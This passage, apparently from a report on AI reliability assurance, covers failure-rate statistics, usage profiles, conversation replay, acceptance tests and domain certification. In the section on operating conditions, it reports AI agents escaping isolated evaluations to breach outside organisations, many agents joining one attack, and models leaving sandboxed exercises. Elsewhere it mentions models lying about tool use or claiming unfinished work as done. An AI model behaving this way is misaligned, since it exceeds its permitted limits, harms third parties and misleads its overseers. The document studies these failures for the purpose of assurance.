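Errors in these labels distort the results just as grader errors do. If 1% of the labels show a pedestrian where there is none, a perfect detector will appear to miss about 1% of pedestrians. That might be tolerable for SMIRK's 7% limit, but it would make a limit of 1 in 10,000 impossible to check.

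The difference lies mainly in how engineers can correct the errors. Once a rule defines which pedestrians count, whether one is standing in the road is a physical fact, and engineers can check it against a laser scan or the next image. They can also correct a label once and reuse it for every detector they test on that image. A language model writes new answers each time, so every new version needs new grades, and the grader's error rates may change with the model's style. A model grader may also share the blind spots of the model it grades in a way that human labellers don't share a detector's.

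Some language tasks are closer to perception in this respect. A stored answer to an arithmetic problem can be used to grade any model, and a program can check whether an agent transferred the right amount. Some driving judgements, such as whether a pedestrian at the kerb intends to cross, are closer to open-ended language.

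## Records of real use

Even with a perfect grader, a measured failure rate applies only to the demands in the test. To predict the failure rate of a live service, testers need its operational profile, which is what people ask for and how often. No published record covers all the uses of a general-purpose model, partly because other companies build it into their products. But OpenAI and Anthropic have published large studies of how people use their services.

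### What people ask chatbots to do

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations sampled from May 2024 to June 2025. They used a language model to assign each message to one of 24 categories, with up to ten earlier messages as context, and grouped the categories into seven topics. Nobody on the team read the messages. They checked the classifier against human judgement on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that users had agreed to share.

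| Topic | July 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | about 5% |
| Images and other media | 2% | just over 7% |
| Everything else (calculated) | about 7% | about 11% |

Anthropic publishes a similar series, the Economic Index, for which Claude answers set questions about anonymised transcripts (Anthropic, 2026). In the March edition, tasks from computing and mathematical occupations made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service (Anthropic, 2026). Programming accounted for only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages. The categories differ, and one study counts conversations while the other counts messages, but the gap is large enough to suggest that people use the two services very differently. A test set that matched ChatGPT's mix of uses would contain too little programming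 to represent Claude.ai.

### How quickly the mix changes

The total variation distance between ChatGPT's topic mixes in July 2024 and July 2025 was about 19 percentage points. Under the mismatch bound, this shift could have raised the failure rate by up to 19 points.

A more realistic estimate depends on which topics the model handles badly. Suppose it fails on 10% of requests for images and other media and 0.5% of everything else. With the 2024 mix, its overall failure rate is 0.69%, so it meets a 1% limit. With the 2025 mix, the rate is about 1.2%. If a topic's share grows by $r$ per month and its failure rate is $g$ higher than the average for other topics, a test result $p$ stays within the limit $\varepsilon$ for about

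$$t = \frac{\varepsilon-p}{r\,g}$$

months. Here that is about eight months. If the model failed on 5% of media requests instead of 10%, it would be about 22 months. Both estimates assume steady growth, but the share of media requests jumped in April 2025, when OpenAI added new image-generation features to ChatGPT. The test result could have gone out of date within weeks of that launch.

Anthropic also found a change in how people use Claude.ai. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of sampled conversations, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes part of the change to school holidays and part to an influx of more casual users.

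For the latest edition, published in June, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day instead of during a single week. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. The new sampling method and the inclusion of the office agent Cowork make it hard to compare these shares with those in the March edition.

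Testers could sample conversations from a whole year to cover these swings, but many of them would be old. A sample from the past month would be more current but would miss seasonal requests such as tax questions.

### What the logs leave out

Chatterji and colleagues studied only ChatGPT's consumer plans. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) acknowledges that leaving out business and education products and the coding agent Codex understates use at work and in education. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which extends the figures to September 2026, has the same gap. The omission can also make trends in the logs misleading. Technical help fell from 12% to 5% of ChatGPT messages, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest this happened because programmers had moved to coding tools outside ChatGPT. If so, the model may be handling more programming than before, even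 though technical help makes up a smaller share of the logged messages.

Harmful demands are probably also underrepresented. The researchers excluded accounts that OpenAI had banned, conversations that users had deleted, and people who had opted out of sharing their messages for training. Rare demands would be hard to find even without these exclusions. A kind of request that makes up one in 10 million messages has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1.1 million. Yet ChatGPT users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, which would include about 260 such requests.

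Logs also omit tasks that people no longer attempt. Suppose a service fails on 60% of train bookings, which make up 5% of its demands, and on 1% of everything else. Its overall failure rate is about 4%. If users give up on booking trains, the rate falls to 1% even though the service has not improved. Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had more successful conversations than newer users, but it could not observe those who had signed up and left. People whose requests failed may have stopped using Claude, which could explain some of the difference.

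Privacy measures remove detail that testers need. Chatterji and colleagues' categories include one for health, fitness, beauty and self-care, which covers questions about both medicine doses and shampoo. Outside testers who know the size of that category still can't tell how many dose questions to write or how to word them. Finer categories would help but would also make it easier to identify individuals.

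Even a complete record of use would not show which demands matter most. Data analysis made up 33.7% of the Claude sessions in a study of research use, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. But the scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked generating ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than data analysis.

Developers can still use logs to find failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI has models search past conversations for signs that a user's mood has worsened, then judge whether ChatGPT did something wrong to cause it. This search cannot measure the total failure rate, because users may not notice a false answer or object to a harmful one they asked for.

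### Replaying conversations through a new model

A developer with access to the original messages can use them directly as a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or lying about the use of tools. The share of replies showing each kind is its predicted rate after release. Once the model is released, the researchers apply the same grader to live conversations and compare the results.

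Researchers studied about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at the live results, although they had updated the method after the model's release. The predictions for earlier models were retrospective. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and measured rates were generally within a factor of two to five of each other.

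When the live rate of a behaviour changed by at least half between releases, the difficult-prompt tests in OpenAI's system cards correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Replay was right 92% of the time for the same behaviours. Only nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour had a comparable test for GPT-5.4, so the sample is small, but the result weakens the case for approving a model because it did better than its predecessor on difficult prompts.

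Replay did not clearly improve on an even simpler forecast, which assumed each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4, but its average score was no better. Its advantage was mainly for behaviours whose rates changed substantially, where it did better in 8 of 11 cases.

The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the measured rate was 35.2. If the limit had been 10 per 100,000, the developer would have approved a model whose measured rate was three and a half times the limit.

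To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own live conversations. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live service. Changes in what users asked would have thrown off the predicted rate of any behaviour by a factor of at most about 2.5. This figure directly measures how much a profile can drift between two releases, at least for ordinary chat. If errors of that size remained after OpenAI fixed the software, a developer would need a predicted rate below 40% of the limit to be reasonably safe, before allowing for sampling error.

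The same grader produced both the predicted and live rates, so their agreement does not show that either is correct. If the grader missed half of all failures before and after release, the two rates could match exactly while both were half the true value. The replay also excluded business customers, other companies' products, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of 1 million.

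Replaying real conversations makes a test harder for the model to recognise. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from live conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the live rate.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and websites that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI therefore uses another model to simulate the tools' responses. For coding tasks, this simulator can consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time and a database of past responses. A third model comparing real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% when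 the simulator had none of these aids.

### A test set that is two to three years old

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used much older conversations from WildChat, which users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. They replayed about 100,000 of these conversations through five newer OpenAI models and compared the results with live failure rates.

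About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the live rate. In the related analysis by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. Old conversations were therefore useful for estimating which failures were common and which were rare, but they would be much less useful for checking a strict limit on failure rates.

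With the old conversations, errors were about 37 times as large for failures that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents as for other kinds. These failures include claiming to have finished work or promising to continue it in the background. WildChat contains few agentic tasks, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages. The mismatch is not due to age alone, because people who accepted free access in exchange for publishing their chats may never have resembled ChatGPT's other users. Even so, a test set can be badly out of date for agents while it is still adequate for chat.

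### When the stated conditions did not hold

A failure rate also depends on operating conditions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation that was supposed to be isolated broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after discovering the breach. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

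In both cases, the boundary that the evaluators had assumed did not hold. Let $b$ be the probability that the isolation fails in an evaluation, $p_{\text{in}}$ the probability of harm to outsiders when it holds, and $p_{\text{out}}$ the probability of harm when it fails. The overall probability is

$$p = (1-b)\,p_{\text{in}} + b\,p_{\text{out}}.$$

Tests inside a working boundary measure only $p_{\text{in}}$, which may be close to zero because the agent cannot reach anyone. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated exercises, GPT-6 Astra left the exercise in about 12% of runs when internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, which gives a rough estimate of $p_{\text{out}}$ for that model. If one evaluation in 100 had such a gap, and the model behaved the same way on real systems, these cases alone would add 0.12 percentage points to the overall rate and exceed a limit of 0.1%.

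Neither incident provides an estimate of $b$, which would require the number of comparable evaluations. Three breached organisations would be a high count in 1,000 evaluations but a low one in 10 million, and some breaches may have gone unnoticed. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined it. The number of agents cannot serve as the denominator, because they had exchanged messages and so did not act independently. For a limit on breaches per evaluation, the attack counts as one failure, however many agents took part.

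Monitoring records can show how many decisions an AI system made, which is the denominator of a failure rate. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's software checked more than a billion decisions by its internal agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. If blocks were independent, a task with 1,000 decisions would have about a 2% chance of at least one block. But the monitor makes mistakes, so the share of blocked decisions is not a failure rate. To estimate the failure rate, Anthropic would need people to review random samples of both blocked and permitted decisions.

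## Requirements written for one deployment

A company that runs a single service can choose its tools, write its instructions and sample its own conversations. It can therefore specify much that the developer of a general-purpose model has to leave unspecified.

### A claim about billing disputes

The billing assistant is modelled on Zhao's customer-support service, which must show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure. Zhao offers that threshold only as an illustration, but specifies the rest of the claim in detail:

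- The population is the company's customers, described by an operational profile of their billing problems, languages and circumstances.
- The unit is one conversation, which starts with a new billing dispute and ends with an answer, a referral to staff, abandonment or a limit on length.
- A serious failure has severity 3 or higher on the company's scale. Examples are materially wrong billing advice, disclosure of private account details and a false report that the dispute is resolved.
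- The configuration includes the model, its instructions and settings, the document search, filters, permissions and routing.
- The claim lasts until a review date, or until a material change in the service, its users or the grading.

The formula for failure-free tests gives $\ln 0.05/\ln 0.975 = 118.3$, so the company needs 119 conversations without a serious failure. If the test allows one such failure, the company needs 188 conversations. A good service is more likely to pass the longer test. A service that fails in 0.5% of conversations has a 55% chance of passing the first test and a 76% chance of passing the second.

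In Zhao's example, a service is rejected with an estimated failure rate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%, which corresponds to about 12 serious failures in 667 conversations. With 25 serious failures in 1,400 conversations, the estimate would still be 1.8%, but the service would pass.

A company can afford this test because the limit is loose. At the limit, a service with 200,000 conversations a month would fail seriously in 5,000 of them. The company also needs a limit on referrals, because an assistant that referred every dispute to staff would easily meet the limit on serious failures.

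Zhao's roadmap for research covers the points where the simple calculation could go wrong, including the wording of questions. Let $P_u(d)$ be the share of disputes of type $d$, and $K_u(x\mid d)$ the share of those that customers express as message $x$. The failure rate is then

$$p=\sum_d P_u(d)\sum_x K_u(x\mid d)\,F(x).$$

Testing only one standard wording of each dispute would miss the inner sum. Zhao cites a study in which reformatting a prompt without changing its meaning shifted an older model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The roadmap also covers writing the claim, estimating the profile, calibrating graders, modelling dependence between conversations, and combining these into a bound with rules for reassessment. Nobody has yet validated the whole method on a live service.

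### A pipeline that reads chemical hazard codes

*More Agents, More Reliable?* examines a working pipeline with a narrow task. Its agents find a substance's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website, capture it as images and extract the hazard codes, which stand for warnings such as "highly flammable liquid and vapour". The researchers tested only the agent that extracts the codes, using saved copies of the pages. They gave nine substances to each of three models ten times and excluded three of the 270 calls because of server errors. An answer counted as correct only if its codes matched the agency's record exactly.

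The researchers declared an operational profile in which 20% of substances have one hazard statement and 80% have two or more. They then estimated failure rates with the method of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues and calculated the result of a majority vote among the models.

| System | Failures, one statement | Failures, two or more | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
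| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Majority vote, calculated from the three models | – | – | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Majority vote, observed | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The vote protected the pipeline from its weakest model but did not clearly beat GPT-5-mini alone. The program that counts the votes can fail too. If it fails on a share $v$ of demands, and at least two models fail with probability $\phi$, the system's failure rate is approximately

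$$p = v + (1-v)\,\phi.$$

Adding more models can't bring the failure rate below $v$. If $v$ were 5%, the calculated range would rise to between 8.3% and 10.8%, so voting would have little advantage over Gemini alone. In the one observed failure of the vote, a server error had removed Gemini's answer. The backup rule then required the other two models to agree, but one of them left out a code.

The estimated ranges show how much the result depends on the assessor's prior, but they leave out sampling error. If GPT-5-mini's 90 correct answers were independent, they would support an upper limit of 3.3% on its error rate. But ten runs on the same page are closer to one test than to ten, and correct answers on nine substances would support a limit of 28%, even if the researchers had chosen the substances at random. When the researchers counted substances instead of runs, the ranges for GPT-5-mini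 and the vote overlapped.

The profile is also an assumption, since nobody measured the 20% and 80% shares. The two groups are defined by the number of hazard statements, which is part of what the agent has to find, so a company would need to sort incoming requests by something it can observe beforehand, such as the size of the molecule. But the small number of substances was the bigger weakness. Letting the share of single-statement substances vary from 5% to 35% only widened the calculated range for the vote from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points.

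### Profiles for financial agents

Banks use agents for many different jobs, so they need a common way to describe each agent's limits. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. Each profile covers one deployed agent and records how independently the agent acts, its operational design domain, which of twelve classes of action it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. The draft lists 52 candidate use cases, from mortgage origination to margin calls.

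In one worked example, an agent reviews a retail bank's alerts about possible money laundering. It may read customer data, draft a narrative and recommend a decision, but an analyst must approve the decision. The agent must not close a case, contact a customer or file a report with a regulator. The claim covers two patterns: splitting payments to avoid reporting rules and moving funds rapidly. It excludes others, such as terrorist financing, and lasts for one month or until a material change.

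Hsu and colleagues also want evidence that the analyst's approval is a real check. If the logs show that analysts accept almost everything without thought, the agent counts as more independent than its settings suggest. A bank can test this by planting harmless but incorrect recommendations. To show with 95% confidence that analysts miss fewer than 10% of such errors, the bank would need to plant at least 29 and have analysts catch every one.

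A bank can compile a profile from its own documents, test the agent itself, or have an independent assessor run the tests. Each profile has *floors*, which are conditions the agent must meet however good its average score is. One floor for the money-laundering agent is that its narratives contain no invented facts. The draft gives no general sample size or confidence level for these conditions, and lists the number of repeated runs as an open question. If an agent invents no facts in 20 independent scenarios, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still about 14%. The profiles define the boundary in more detail than Zhao does, but they lack his statistical rule for acceptance. Hsu and colleagues have not yet reported results from a pilot.

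### Tools, filters and referral to a person

The simplest way to set a boundary is to leave out a tool. If the anti-money-laundering agent has no access to the filing system, no message can make it file a report, although it can still give an analyst bad advice.

For text, the company can filter incoming messages or refer difficult ones to a person. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tests a referral rule in which a model answers only when its stated confidence meets a threshold. The paper accepts a threshold only if the upper bound on the error rate among answered questions is below a limit.

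With a 20% limit on the error rate, three combinations of model and question set qualified. One model answered 99.8% of the questions on the ARC benchmark and got 8.1% of them wrong, but it could answer only 43.6% on another benchmark, TruthfulQA. With a 10% limit, no combination qualified, partly because the samples were too small to prove such a low rate. When the researchers applied thresholds chosen on ARC to TruthfulQA, error rates exceeded the 20% limit by up to about 30 percentage points. A company would therefore have to set its referral threshold using its own customers' questions.

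### Certifying that a model stays on topic

A filter that works in tests may still fail against a new attack. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, look for a guarantee that holds for every input. Let $\mathbb{F}$ be the set of forbidden outputs, such as advice on tax fraud from a health chatbot. A system $M$ has a *domain certificate* at level $\varepsilon$ if

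$$M(y\mid x)\le\varepsilon \quad\text{for every input } x \text{ and every } y\in\mathbb{F},$$

where $M(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the system produces output $y$ in response to $x$.

Their method, VALID, uses two models. A general model $L$ proposes an answer. A much smaller guide model $G$, trained only on text from the permitted domain, then calculates how likely that answer would be as text in the domain. The system returns the answer only if

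$$L(y\mid x)\le 2^{kN_y}\,G(y),$$

where $N_y$ is the answer's length in tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, and $k$ sets how strict the check is. Otherwise it tries again, up to $T$ times, and then declines to answer. In any one try, the general model proposes $y$ with probability $L(y\mid x)$, and the system can return $y$ only when this probability is below the threshold. Over $T$ tries,

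$$M(y\mid x)\le T\,2^{kN_y}\,G(y).$$

The right-hand side does not contain the user's message $x$, so an attacker can't raise the bound by rewording the message. Suppose the guide gives each token of a ten-token forbidden answer a probability of 0.01. With $k=2$ and one try, the bound is $(4\times0.01)^{10}$, or about $10^{-14}$. Even if an attacker got the general model to produce this answer almost every time, $L(y\mid x)$ would be far above the threshold and the system would reject the answer.

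The check also rejects some good answers. In their medical experiment, Emde and colleagues measured the effect of this on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. They counted an item as correct only if the general model chose the right option and VALID accepted the correct written answer.

| Certificate level $\varepsilon$ | Score on PubMedQA |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 66.7% |
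| $10^{-10}$ | 47.7% |

At $10^{-5}$, the system rejected 15% of the permitted answers in a separate test.

The certificate limits the probability of each forbidden output separately, not the probability of producing any of them. For a service that handles 10 requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden response a year, Emde and colleagues suggest $\varepsilon \approx 10^{-9}$. At about 315 million requests a year, that allows any particular response about 0.3 times a year. For 1,000 forbidden responses, the separate bounds add up to 315 a year, and each response can be reworded in many ways. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the total is intractable to calculate. They also cannot list every forbidden output, so they certify the system against a finite test set.

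The guide also does not take the question as input. "Once a year" is a normal answer for a tax chatbot, so the check could accept it as a reply to someone who asks how often to shower. A small guide cannot reliably tell good medical advice from bad, either. VALID can help keep the billing assistant on the subject of bills, but the company would still need Zhao's test to find out whether the assistant's advice is right.

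### When the model changes

All this evidence applies to one version of the service, and language models change often. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites a study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. An update that is better on average can still make some results worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined five updates within model families and found no single signal that predicted which cases would get worse.

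The company can postpone the problem by staying on one version of the model, if the provider allows it. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) reviewed nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine used version identifiers, but only five documented a way to keep the service on one snapshot. None published enough information for a customer to check that the model it receives is the one covered by the safety evaluation.

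When a change does come, the company can rerun its old test conversations on the new version. If the old version failed at a rate of $p_{\text{old}}$ and the new one fails on a further share $r$ of conversations that the old one handled correctly, then

$$p_{\text{new}}\le p_{\text{old}}+r.$$

Even a small $r$ can matter. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether search results are relevant. From Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, 2.3% of cases got worse with one prompt, and the share was generally much higher with another. If 2.3% of billing conversations became serious failures, a service that was exactly at the 2.5% limit could reach 4.8%.

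*RADE* (2026) suggests a warning signal based on the share of requests for which the type of outcome changes, for example from an answer to a referral. Measuring this takes less work than a full test because no grader has to judge the answers. However, it misses cases where a correct answer becomes a wrong one, so it can prompt a full test but not replace it.

Chishti and colleagues propose that each company set its own limit for each risk and block any update that breaks one. They tried this on seven Claude models with 25 programming prompts. Authentication and database code stayed fairly stable, while structured data output often changed. One database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day. The cause could be a silent update, as they suggest, or ordinary variation between runs. They chose their limits by intuition and leave the statistics as an open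 problem.

Frequent testing raises the chance of a wrong acceptance, just as testing many variants does. If a company tests a new version every month, and every version is just over the limit, it has about a 46% chance of accepting at least one in a year.

### What small companies can afford

If two reviewers each spend ten minutes on a conversation, grading 119 conversations takes about 40 hours, which is manageable once but burdensome every month. A failure-rate limit of 0.1% would require 2,995 failure-free conversations and about 1,000 hours of grading. A shop with 50 disputes a month would need more than two months to collect 119 conversations, and the model might change in that time.

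Small companies could share the work. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes reusable modules for the written argument, so that a company would replace only the specific claim and the evidence. This saves drafting but not testing. Hsu and colleagues go further for agents that a company builds on a common platform. An assessor verifies the platform's controls once, and each agent's profile refers to that result. If the platform's guarantee fails, every profile that relies on it becomes void.

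A firm that sells the same billing assistant to 500 shops could also test it on conversations from all of them. That would make 119 conversations easy to find, but the average could hide poor results at a shop whose documents are out of date, so each shop would need a smaller check of its own.

### What a developer could certify

The model's developer can run far more tests than any shop, but it does not know the shop's customers or instructions. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) divides the responsibility in an example about a fictional firm, RobotCorp, which uses a Gemini model to change its software. RobotCorp vouches for the model in RobotCorp's own configuration, including the permissions and surrounding software, but not for the model as supplied.

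A developer's evidence would be easier to reuse if it came with conditions attached. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes this for safety-relevant machine-learned components, whose guarantees would vary with conditions such as rain, wind and time of day. A language model's developer could similarly publish an upper bound $u_s$ on the failure rate for each language and task $s$. A deployer whose use has shares $w_s$ could then calculate

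$$p\le\sum_s w_s\,u_s.$$

If the bound is 0.5% for billing questions in English and 3% in Portuguese, the overall bound is 1.0% for a service where 20% of questions are in Portuguese and 1.5% where 40% are. To have 95% confidence in the overall bound, the developer could establish each of the two language bounds at 97.5% confidence.

This calculation assumes that the deployer's instructions, documents and customers do not change the failure rate within each language. They may well change it, so Hsu and colleagues accept a supplier's evidence as an input to a profile but never as a substitute for one. The deployer could still use the developer's figures to decide where to concentrate its tests.

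Across the parts of a requirement, the work could be divided as follows:

| Part | Developer could supply | Deployer must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Failure-rate bounds by language and task | Its customers' mix of questions and their wording |
| Failure and limit | Rates for failures common to many services | The harm each failure does and the rate it can tolerate |
| Configuration | A fixed version and notice of changes | Instructions, documents, tools and filters |
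| Grader | Error rates on stated tasks | Error rates on its own conversations |
| Attackers | Success rates for a stated attacker and number of attempts | The number of attempts its service permits |

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes explicit contracts between components, which could let engineers replace a model and redo only the affected evidence. The paper presents this as a research agenda and notes that the underlying theory needs strengthening. Customers would also need to be able to check which version they receive, and outsiders would need to be free to test it. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it.

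### Filters have failure rates too

Zhao's claim covers only conversations that begin with a billing dispute, so the company relies on a filter to stop the others. Suppose 2% of all conversations are off topic, the filter misses 5% of those, and half of the missed ones end in a serious failure. They add

$$0.02\times0.05\times0.5=0.05\%$$

to the failure rate across all conversations. That is small compared with 2.5%, but it would use up half of a 0.1% limit. The filter also turns customers away. If it wrongly blocks 1% of genuine questions, about 1,960 of the month's 200,000 conversations end for no good reason.

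The company can reply by treating the filter as part of the service and counting every conversation, whatever its subject. A sample of 119 would then contain only two or three off-topic conversations, so the filter also needs its own test. It would have to stop 59 off-topic messages in a row to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of them. The test messages must resemble those that customers send. The company needs a separate limit for requests that people deliberately disguise, as it would for any model.

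### Assistants offered to everyone

ChatGPT is also a single service with one operator and a known configuration, but it has no narrow purpose. Writing the requirement for one deployment therefore does not by itself solve the scope problem that Khlaaf described for general-purpose models.

Hsu and colleagues meet a similar problem with platforms that bank staff use to build their own agents. At BNY, a US bank, 20,000 employees do this. The researchers conclude that one profile for a whole platform would be too broad to be useful. They propose a baseline profile that covers only containment, such as limits on how independently any agent can act, which actions it can take and what data each session can reach. The profile does not cover the quality of an agent's work. The operator of a general assistant could offer the same kind of guarantee for its tools.

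The operator can also set limits on particular failures, such as lying about tool use, across all its traffic. OpenAI already estimates that failure from replayed conversations. But an operator can set such limits only for failures that it has thought of and a grader can recognise.

It could narrow the scope further by directing some requests, such as questions about medicine doses, to specialised services with their own instructions, sources and limits. Each service could have a claim like Zhao's, and the program directing the requests would need a test like the filter's. The general assistant would still handle requests that fit none of these services, and the objection still holds for those requests.
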